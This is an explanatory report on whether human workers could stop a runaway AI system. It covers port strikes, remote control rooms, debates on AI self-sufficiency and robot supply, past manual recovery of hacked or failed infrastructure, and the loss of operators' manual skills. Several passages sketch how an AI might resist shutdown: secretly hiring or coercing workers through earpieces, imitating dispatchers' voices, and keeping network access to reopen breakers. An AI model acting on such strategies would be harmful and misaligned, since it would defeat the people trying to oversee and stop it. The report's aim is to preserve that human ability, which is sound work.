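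The employers are probably right that a busier terminal can employ more people, but their evidence is selective. Hours could have grown at the automated terminals partly because they took cargo from the others, and neither group gives the hours of work per container.

Labor Notes, a magazine sympathetic to unions, suggests that employers also want automation in order to "blunt the effect of job actions." The employers' documents don't mention this motive, but automation can weaken job actions whether or not employers intend it to. Even a terminal that hires more people can become harder to shut down if the added workers do jobs that can be left undone for a month.

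### Refusing work to stop an AI system

A small group of workers can disrupt a port if they control its gates. About 250 watchmen, roughly 2 percent of the workforce, control the gates at terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, the busiest container port complex in the United States. Employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative deal on November 21, according to Reuters' *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal* (2026).

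The ports' record cargo that September included equipment for building AI data centers. A long dock strike would therefore slow construction, particularly by delaying heavy items such as transformers and chillers. Finished chips are light and expensive enough to ship by air. A strike would have almost no effect on the AI systems already running, because their servers can go for months without new parts.

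Dockworkers have refused particular cargo for reasons other than pay. In 1984, union members in San Francisco unloaded a ship but left its South African cargo on board for about ten days to protest apartheid, until a federal court intervened. Dockworkers could in principle refuse only the equipment bound for one company's data center, which would be more precise than most physical means of stopping an AI system. But they would have to know what is in the container, and driverless vehicles carry containers to the stack without anyone looking at them.

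The law also limits workers' ability to stop AI systems by striking. In the 2025 contract, the ILA gave up the right to strike until 2030, except over specific breaches such as an employer's refusal to follow the technology rules. Members may still decline to cross another union's genuine picket line. US labor law protects workers who walk out over abnormally dangerous conditions, but only at their own workplace, so it would not protect a walkout over a dangerous AI system in another state. The president can also ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety, though President Biden chose not to in 2024.

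### Control rooms and network links

Remote operation lets fewer people stop the same equipment. Longshore workers can run yard cranes from offices, and one person can operate several at a time, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). In a hypothetical yard with 30 cranes and one operator in each cab, a full walkout takes 30 people per shift. If each operator runs five cranes from an office, it takes six, and a supervisor with the right password could stop all 30 alone.

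A smaller group of strikers is also easier to replace. In 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not struck kept at least half of the flights going. To replace six operators, an employer would need only a few managers who know the system. It could also keep a second control room elsewhere, with its own staff, and switch to it if the staff of the first went on strike.

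Every remote control room also depends on a network link. In November 2023, the port operator DP World disconnected its Australian systems from the internet after finding intruders in them. For about three days, trucks could not collect or deliver containers at its terminals in four cities, although no crane had broken. Those terminals handle around 40 percent of the country's container trade.

How a machine reacts to a lost link depends on how automated it is. A remotely operated crane stops, so cutting its cable or jamming its radio is enough to halt it. A more autonomous machine may carry on until it needs help. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis asked its remote staff to confirm what to do. Staff couldn't answer the requests as fast as they arrived, and cars stood still at intersections. As machines need less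 of this help, cutting the link will stop fewer of them.

A government that shut down the internet to isolate an AI system would also stop many of the ports and vehicles that people operate remotely. Mines and railways often have private networks, so some of them would keep running.

If an AI system took over a control room, the reliable way to stop a machine would be to use the button, breaker or fuel valve at the machine itself. Someone at a staffed terminal can walk to it in minutes, but Rio Tinto's control room in Perth is about two hours by plane from the mines.

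## Could AI systems keep themselves running with no human labor?

No AI system today could keep itself running without human labor. If everyone whose labor supports the data centers stopped working, the data centers would eventually stop running too. Forecasts of when machines could do all of that work range from within ten years to never.

### Why an AI might need people alive

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that an AI system that killed all humans would also destroy itself. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second.

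AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate. Their chips last about five to seven years, and the supply chain that replaces them is one of the most complicated ever built. A few companies in different parts of the world control each step, and much of what their engineers know has never been written down. If people stopped doing this work, the power would probably fail before the chips did, because some servers could run for years without a technician. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it has a strong reason to keep the people who do this work alive.

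Heninger thinks an AI would have to practice the work needed to keep itself running, because otherwise it would be risking its future on untested skills. Heninger also thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying. This is less reassuring because companies are already automating these industries for profit, so an AI could practice openly as part of ordinary business.

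Heninger accepts that an AI might instead persuade or enslave the workers it needs, but expects this to be hard because there are so many of them in so many countries. A reader commented under the essay that Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious partial solutions. The argument also covers only extinction, and an AI could perhaps take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical jobs.

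### What self-sufficiency would take

*Self-sufficient AI* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, with all the equipment that supports them, that could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. The equipment has to be in place already. An AI that could run a power plant does not count if people still run the plants.

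To stay switched on, such a population would need robots to maintain its power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, it would also have to:

- mine high-purity quartz and turn it into silicon wafers;
- etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using light;
- build data centers and power plants;
- move materials between all these places;
- make and repair the robots that do the rest.

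A robot fleet can sustain itself only if each robot does more work in its lifetime than it takes to repair and replace it, including a share of the mining and parts manufacturing. Suppose repair and replacement take 1,000 hours of robot labor per robot. If robots last 700 hours, about a month of nonstop use, the fleet shrinks however good its software is. If they last 20,000 hours, each has 19,000 hours left for work on power plants and chip factories.

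A self-supporting industry might start small. In *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark describes a 2016 paper by NASA researchers on using robots to build one on the moon. The researchers thought 12 to 41 metric tons of equipment from Earth could be enough to start, and that the process would take a few decades. The first machines would make crude metals and solar cells. Earth would keep sending computers, motors and sensors until later generations of machines could make them.

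### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. The magazine *Asterisk* published a debate between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

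Cotra expects AI research to be automated first and physical work to follow. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, measures automation by how much output would fall if people vanished from an industry. In every major sector, output would still fall by 100 percent; even the best farm machinery, for instance, would sit idle. She expects AI to be able to make some progress in AI research on its own within a couple of years, and thinks the resulting systems would learn mining or chipmaking from far less data than today's models need. The remaining work would then mostly be building and deploying enough robots.

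Lee's doubts come from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee cannot say exactly why. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

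Lunch delivery has thinner margins than AI chips, though, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that the incentive to automate a chip plant would be much stronger. Cotra also thinks it possible that a superintelligent AI could do without humanoid robots by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that might take decades of new science.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

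Both said they would watch how many humanoid robots companies make. That number is rising fast, but estimates of it differ.

| Who counted | What they counted | Shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | over 22,000 |
| IDC | Worldwide | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers only | over 30,000 |
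| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China only | over 40,000 |

The IDC figure comes from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), the highest from Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), and the others from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The two highest counts come from Chinese industry groups, which may use a looser definition.

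IDC reports that robot shipments grew 432 percent in a year and expects them to pass 750,000 in 2030, which means roughly doubling every year. If production started from 50,000 in 2026 and kept doubling, the total ever made would pass 6 million in 2032 and 100 million in 2036. That would fit Cotra's forecast, provided the robots were good enough and lasted.

Many of these robots do nothing an AI system would need. Gasgoo's examples include more than 300 robots that perform and give tours at a theme park, and 100 shopping guides in ASDA stores. Others work in factories. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a robot on trial at a Chinese electronics maker finished 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to the robot's maker. It also quotes a manager at Aitu, which makes garment robots, as saying the robots still can't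 run a whole production flow without people. Aitu's robots work at 20 to 30 percent of a person's efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

BMW has tried humanoid robots from the company Figure at its South Carolina plant. An earlier model loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 1,250 hours, about seven months of work for one full-time employee, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Its forearm broke most often. In August 2026 a BMW manager said the robots were "still slower than humans," according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

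### Hands that wear out

Cotra suspects that robots are limited mainly by their software, as self-driving cars were. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks robots' bodies, especially their hands, are not good enough either. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

Experts on robots disagree just as widely. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem," while the roboticist Rodney Brooks said the first profitable use of humanoids, even with minimal dexterity, was more than ten years away, according to Scientific American. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids.

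Tesla's Optimus robot provides evidence for both sides. The company was building several hundred a week by September 2026, but the hands broke and the AI could not apply what it had learned to new situations (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). A month later, Elon Musk delayed deliveries to outside customers until around the end of 2027, saying the company still had to make sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The robot's fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects, and unlike skin, they do not heal.

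Durability matters as much as the number of robots a factory can make. Tesla has designed its production line for a million robots a year, which could keep only about 83,000 working if each lasted a month, but 10 million if each lasted ten years. In Lee's view, a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out is not a substitute for a worker, however capable it is when it is working.

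### Chip plants and telephone poles

Even good robots would need to know how to run chip plants. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

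Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that more capable systems will work it out by trial and error. AI developers are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Lee agrees that companies will try to remove people from their plants, but he doubts this would speed up a plant much, since machines already do most of the routine work and the staff are there largely to fix the machines.

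Workers' unwritten knowledge may be recorded. Clark describes Tactus, a thin knitted glove from Meta that records the position of a worker's hand and the force at each fingertip. Workers who wear such gloves produce training data for robots, and gradually give up some of their power to stop the work by leaving.

Lee's other objection is that small jobs are scattered everywhere. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. He expects specialized robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, because they are cheaper and sturdier than humanoids, and people to do the rest. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. If machines did 99 percent of that work, a few hundred thousand people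 would still be needed.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these remaining tasks, much as one language model learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time.

### A few thousand people with earpieces

An AI system does not need to be fully self-sufficient to survive a strike. Cotra describes a weaker milestone, in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions, while machines do nearly everything else. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

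Cotra thinks thousands of people, alongside millions of robots, might be enough to keep AI systems running, while Lee thinks it would take closer to tens of millions of people. Lee adds that if an AI needed only a thousand pairs of hands, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

Whether a boycott could work depends on how many workers an AI needs. If 10 million people could do the work and 1 percent were willing, the AI would have 100,000 workers, which is too few if it needs a million but twice as many as necessary if it needs 50,000. Heninger's argument also weakens as the number needed falls, since an AI that needs only a few people can harm everyone else without endangering itself. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough.

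An AI might be able to recruit the workers with money alone. Ten thousand workers at $200,000 a year would cost $2 billion, about a fifth of what a gigawatt of AI computing earns in a year by the lower of the estimates above. The wages could come from an ordinary company, so nobody would have to know that an AI was the employer. Clark imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear gloves like Meta's, so that it could guide their hands and collect data at the same time. Coerced workers could still do the job badly on purpose, though an AI watching through head-mounted cameras would catch some of this.

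The jobs Lee describes are spread across many places, which is the best protection against AI systems keeping themselves running by hiring untrained people and instructing them through earpieces. Someone hired in Texas can't repair a pump in Chile.

Workers may not know when they have lost the power to stop the system. Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered tasks and nobody is sure how hard those workers would be to replace.

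### What would change the forecasts

Cotra would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if automation of the chip and power industries stalled. She wants to see a graph of how robot hands improve. Lee would move closer to her view if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. If robots improved but few of them were humanoid, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

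So far, the shipment figures support Cotra, while the tasks the robots do and how soon they break support Lee. People would learn the most about their own leverage from knowing how many workers the AI industry could lose without stopping. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, count these workers, and repeat the count over time.

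## What happened when people had to run infrastructure by hand?

When hackers or faults have disabled the systems that run infrastructure, staff have usually restored service within hours or days, partly by operating the equipment by hand. In Ukraine in 2015, crews drove to substations and restored power within six hours. In the United States in 2021, a pipeline company that had planned poorly for manual operation kept most of its system shut for five days. These cases are the best available evidence on whether people could keep essential services running while they switched off an AI system that ran them.

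### What a control room can see and do

The screens in a grid control room show a diagram of lines and substations, with voltage readings and the position of each breaker. The software is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). When an operator clicks on a breaker to open it, the command travels over a data link to a small computer at the substation called the remote terminal unit. The unit triggers the mechanism that pulls the breaker's contacts apart, then reports the new position to the operator, who never sees the breaker itself.

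The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes the usually unstaffed substations that connect wind and solar farms to the Polish grid. They have a remote terminal unit, a local screen, a main and a backup data link, and protection relays, which detect a short circuit and cut it off without waiting for a command.

A worker on site can do things the control room can't. Breakers commonly have a local control switch that makes them ignore remote commands, and a button or lever that works without the network. Many valves have a handwheel, though a big one may need hundreds of turns. But some equipment can't run without its controllers. A steam turbine, for example, needs constant small adjustments that nobody could make quickly enough by hand.

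Losing the control room does not by itself cause a power outage, because breakers stay as they are until something moves them. An analyst at SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, had seen many SCADA systems fail without causing one. The danger is that operators can't respond to the next fault.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On December 23, 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of one another. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government account based on interviews with the companies' staff. The US later attributed the attack to Russia.

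The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the center that shares threat warnings among North American grid companies. They had stolen passwords and learned to use three different control systems. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators watching helplessly as the hackers moved the cursors on their screens and shut down substations. The usual count is at least 27 substations, but one of the three companies alone reported 30.

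The hackers also tried to make sure that nobody could undo the damage remotely:

- they changed passwords and wiped computers;
- they cut the backup power to a control center;
- they flooded a call center with thousands of calls;
- they corrupted the devices that pass commands to equipment in the substations.

The control rooms could not have closed the breakers even with new computers, so field crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual control, and closed the breakers by hand. Power came back everywhere within three to six hours.

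Two months later, CISA found all three companies still working under constraints, and Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit company spent months in manual mode because it could not trust its networks. The companies were lucky that the weather was unusually warm for December, and their customers were used to power cuts.

SANS praised the crews but warned that utilities that relied more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The Ukrainian companies were automated enough for an intruder to open their breakers remotely, but still had the equipment and people to close them locally.

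### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro is one of the world's largest aluminum producers. Late on March 18, 2019, its staff noticed ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the owner pays. The attack affected 32,000 employees and operations in 40 countries, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*.

The company isolated its plants in Europe and the United States and switched to manual operations, as *Norwegian aluminum producer hit by cyberattack* (2019) reported the next day. Workers used printed orders and paper procedures, and some retired employees came back to help because they remembered how the plants ran before computers. Smelters could not wait for the repairs, because the metal in their cells solidifies after several hours without heat.

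Manual operation worked better in some parts of the company than in others. Hydro reported that four of its five business areas, including the smelters, produced close to normal, though with a lot of extra labor. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminum into shapes for customers, had stoppages at several plants. About a week after the attack, most of the division was running at 70 to 80 percent of capacity, but the unit that makes building systems was almost at a standstill. Losing the order system probably did more harm to the extrusion plants because their workers need to know which shape each customer wants, while a smelter makes much the same metal every day.

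The attack cost an estimated 300 million to 350 million Norwegian kroner (about $35 million to $40 million) in the first quarter of 2019 alone, according to Argus Media's *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge*. The whole company's underlying operating profit that quarter was $64 million. Hydro did not pay the ransom. It cleaned or restored every computer and server it owned, and had to postpone its quarterly results until June.

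### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 100 million gallons of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel a day from Texas to the New York area, close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a control room computer. By 6:10 a.m. the staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline.

The hackers had locked Colonial's business computers. The company shut down the pipeline because it could not rule out that they had also reached the pipeline's controls, though investigators found no sign that they had. Over the following days, employees ran some smaller branch lines by hand, along with one longer section between North Carolina and Maryland for as long as the fuel stored there lasted. The main lines stayed shut until the evening of May 12, and service returned to normal about three days later.

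Drivers meanwhile rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of gas stations ran dry. Trucks could not have replaced the pipeline, because matching its volume would have taken about 11,000 tankers a day. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

A year later, the US pipeline safety agency proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million. Its inspectors alleged that the company had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this had worsened the national shortage. Colonial had workers and valves but apparently no tested procedure for using them across the whole system.

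### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during snow and severe cold in Poland, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. In July 2026, Polish authorities attributed the main attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

At the wind and solar farms, the hackers destroyed remote terminal units, often by logging in with the default password and loading corrupted software. Grid companies lost contact with the sites, which kept generating power. CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilized the grid, although a minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. At the larger heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security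 software blocked the program meant to erase the computers.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closest to failing. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the hackers started from a wind farm whose only link to the plant was a private cellular network that grid companies use to reach remote equipment. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant, also with a default password, and used it to enter the plant's own network.

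At about 7 a.m. the hackers stopped the controllers for the steam turbine and the water treatment system and locked them with new passwords. Around 7:30 the staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity throughout.

Staff restored the controllers because they could stand next to them and erase them, including the password, and had kept copies of the programs. Nobody ran the turbine by hand, so this was not manual operation of the kind seen in Ukraine. The staff did not know they were under attack and blamed a contractor's mistake, because the plant was undergoing maintenance. The hackers were still in the network until about 10:10, and a more persistent intruder might have stopped the controllers again.

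The reset also deleted the controllers' logs, which is partly why CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. It believes that private cellular networks in many other countries have the same weakness.

### Restarting a grid in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. European investigators traced the collapse to a rapid rise in voltage, which made one generator after another disconnect. Nobody had attacked the grid. The Spanish government said the country lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, around 60 percent of what it was using.

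The Ukrainian crews reclosed breakers on a live grid. Restarting a dead one is much harder, because most power plants need outside electricity to run their pumps and fans before they can generate any. A few plants can start alone, which engineers call black-start capability. Hydroelectric dams are the best suited to this, because a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open the gates and let water turn the turbines. Some gas turbines have a diesel engine to start them. Most wind and solar farms can't start alone, because their electronics synchronize to a grid that is already running.

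Grid operators then rebuild the system in stages:

1. They open breakers across the dead grid, so that the first power reaches only the lines they choose.
2. A black-start plant starts and energizes a line to a bigger plant, which uses the power to start its own equipment.
3. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks. If they add too many at once, the frequency falls and the plants shut down again.
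4. They join the separate powered areas, called islands, once their voltage, frequency and timing match.

The transmission operators, Red Eléctrica in Spain and REN in Portugal, directed the restoration and told plant owners and local utilities when to connect. Spain could also draw power from its neighbors. The first line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link to Morocco about 20 minutes later. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants started without power from the grid.

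Portugal's grid connects only to Spain's, so it had to rely at first on two black-start plants, a dam and a gas plant. Both failed on early attempts. One started about three and a half hours after the collapse, and the other after about five. REN had the Portuguese transmission grid working again shortly after midnight, nearly 12 hours after the blackout began, and Red Eléctrica finished in Spain at about 4 a.m.

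Rescuers had to get about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Several people died, including a family in northwestern Spain poisoned by generator fumes. A Spanish business association put the economic loss at about €1.6 billion.

Very little of the restart was done by hand. Control rooms still had working screens, and batteries kept the substation equipment running. Those batteries typically last several hours, after which crews have to visit the substations, so a slow restart gets harder as it goes on. None of the five cases combined a total blackout with hostile control systems. That combination would have forced operators to rebuild the grid by telephone, with a person at every important breaker.

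### Where manual work succeeded

| Case | Manual work | Service restored | Normal operation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Closed breakers at substations | 3 to 6 hours | Months |
| Norsk Hydro | Ran plants from paper | Mostly uninterrupted, except Extruded Solutions | Months |
| Colonial | Ran a few sections of pipeline | 5 days | About 8 days |
| Poland, smaller heat plant | Reset and reloaded controllers | Never lost for customers | Not published |
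| Spain and Portugal | Little; mostly remote switching | 12 to 16 hours | Days, for some nuclear reactors |

Most basically, people needed equipment they could operate on site. A breaker is ideal because it has only two positions and stays where a worker leaves it. Hydro's smelters could keep making metal while the office computers were down. The Polish turbine could not run without its controllers, so the staff had to repair them first.

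Staff also had to know how to work without computers. The Ukrainian crews knew where the substations were and how to switch them safely, and Hydro's returning retirees knew the paper system. Colonial's experience suggests that individual skill isn't enough if nobody has planned how the parts of the operation fit together. People lose such skills when they stop using them, and several of these companies relied on knowledge from before they automated.

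The small scale of the Ukrainian outage probably mattered as much as the crews' skill. Suppose a utility has 10 crews, and each needs an hour to drive to a substation and switch it. They can visit 30 substations in three hours, which is roughly what happened in Ukraine. Visiting 3,000 would take them 300 hours, or more than 12 days without a break. E-ISAC and SANS rate the outage as low in severity for the country's whole power system, since it affected a small share of customers for a few hours. The phones, roads and fuel supplies that the crews relied on were working almost everywhere else.

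### If an AI system were in the controls

These incidents were attacks by people and a technical fault, and none involved an out-of-control AI system. The Ukrainian case is the most relevant to stopping one. It showed that a person at a breaker can overrule whoever holds the control room, and crews who can close a breaker by hand can also open one. The attack cut off a little over 130 megawatts, according to SEL, which makes protective equipment for power grids. A 1-gigawatt AI campus uses more than seven times as much, so one crew at its substation could disconnect more load than the hackers did at dozens of substations. The campus would then switch to its backup power.

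An AI system would probably persist longer than the hackers in Ukraine and Poland, who did their damage and left within hours. If it kept its access, it could reopen breakers as fast as the control room closed them, so workers would have to leave equipment under local control and disconnect the network before repairing anything. CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process." E-ISAC and SANS recommend preparing to cut off whole sections of the network and allow only manual operation.

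Such a system could also attack many more places at once. E-ISAC and SANS suggest that a utility could borrow spare parts and people from its peers, but the peers would have none to lend if they were under attack too. An AI system that could imitate a dispatcher's voice might also send crews to the wrong substations, whereas the hackers in Ukraine only jammed a call center. Utilities could guard against this with radios that don't rely on their computer networks and code words agreed in person.

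Switching off an AI system on purpose would be easier in one respect than any of these emergencies, because it could be planned. The Ukrainian crews had no warning, and Hydro's managers learned of their attack in the middle of the night. A government that decided to take an AI system out of the country's power and water companies could choose a mild week in spring, put people at the substations first, and have the order lists printed the day before.

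## How is the ability to run infrastructure by hand lost, and can it be kept?

Companies gradually lose the ability to run infrastructure by hand as operators stop practicing, remote control replaces people on site, and new machines arrive without manual controls. They can cheaply keep much of this ability for simple equipment such as valves and breakers if they plan for a minimum service instead of the normal one. Nobody can run a wind turbine or a solar farm by hand, so its owner needs a simpler automatic system to fall back on.

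### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automating an industrial plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers often consider operators unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually include handling rare emergencies. Automation also takes away the routine work that used to prepare operators for them.

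An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. Bainbridge argued that someone who has only watched the automatic system for years may have become a beginner again. That person takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Watching the screens doesn't keep people ready either. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Some plants make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

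### Staff, equipment and knowledge

Skill is one of four things a company can lose, and the other three can disappear even if every operator stays in practice.

The most obvious loss is staff. Suppose a water company runs 40 pumping stations from one control room. Keeping one person at every station around the clock would take 168 people working 40 hours a week, or, in an emergency, 80 people working 12-hour shifts every day. A company that had kept only 30 field technicians could not run all the stations by hand, however skilled they were.

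The ability to run infrastructure by hand can also be lost when equipment is replaced. Older valves and breakers have a handwheel or a switch, but the local control on newer machines may be a touchscreen that depends on the same computer as the remote one. Workers can disconnect a wind or solar farm by hand, but they have never been able to run one that way, because a wind turbine's controller constantly adjusts the angle of the blades, and a solar farm's inverters, which convert the panels' output into the alternating current that the grid uses, switch thousands of times a second. As such equipment spreads, people will probably keep the ability to stop power sources manually long after they lose the ability to operate them.

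Operators also need to know how the whole system behaves, for example how fast a reservoir empties or which pump to start first. Bainbridge thought people learn this only by acting and seeing what happens, so without practice they forget most of what they learn in a classroom. In 1983 the new automated plants were "riding on their skills", because the people monitoring them were former manual operators. Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills, and most of those operators have since retired. Companies can sometimes call retirees back, as Norsk Hydro did, but only for a few years after they retire, and only if the plant still works the way they remember.

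### What pilots forget

Researchers have studied the loss of manual skill much more closely in airline pilots than in people who run power grids or waterworks. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. Only two ever practiced flying with the autopilot off and without the display that tells pilots how to steer. None still practiced navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

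The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill. While approaching the airport area, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds when flying without either aid and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference too small to be statistically significant. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out which instrument was wrong.

| Task | Pilots who made a serious error, out of 16 |
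|---|---|
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Find the point for abandoning a landing | 7 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Keep a safe speed when all speed readings were wrong | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without making any of the errors the researchers counted. In the last test in the table, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Nearly all the pilots noticed each time that something was wrong, but five of them never checked the faulty altimeter against the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

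Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight also made more navigation errors. Mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep these skills by closely following what the computer does, but acknowledge that it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

The sample was small, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who regularly flew without automation, so the results show what these pilots couldn't do but not how much skill they had lost. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe is better evidence of loss. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, then stopped them from flying for four months. Afterward, the pilots could still handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

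*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study than the one by Casner and colleagues, is less reassuring about hand skills. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a manual instrument landing, and their accuracy differed significantly with their level of practice and training. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 10 knots too fast or 300 feet too high, so they may have missed a smaller decline.

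### From cockpits to pumps and power lines

The pilot studies are a bad sign for industries such as power and water, where the skills that pilots lost are the ones that matter most. Closing a breaker takes no fine coordination, but the operator has to know which breakers to close, in what order, and whether to believe the readings.

Operators on the ground usually have more time than pilots. A pilot whose speed readings fail may have seconds to respond, while a town with a full reservoir may have most of a day before it runs out of water. The grid falls in between, since a fault can spread in seconds but restarting the grid after a blackout takes hours.

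Rules on practice vary a lot between industries. Under US rules, a pilot who has not flown on instruments for six months must practice before doing so again. Operators of US nuclear plants train on a simulator that copies their own control room. NERC, the North American grid reliability body, requires control room staff to train every year in restarting the grid, and requires a test of each black-start plant at least every three years. But field crews with special tasks in a restart need only two hours of training every two years. A small water company may have no drills at all.

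### AI in the control room

Control rooms had automation long before AI, but AI could make the loss of skill and knowledge worse. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, lists how companies use AI. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

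| Where | What AI does |
|---|---|
| Controllers on the equipment | Spots unusual readings, balances loads |
| Control room | Warns operators of early signs of a fault |
| Whole site | Predicts when parts need maintenance, recommends actions |
| Business offices | Language models and agents improve workflows and analyze data, often exported from the plant |

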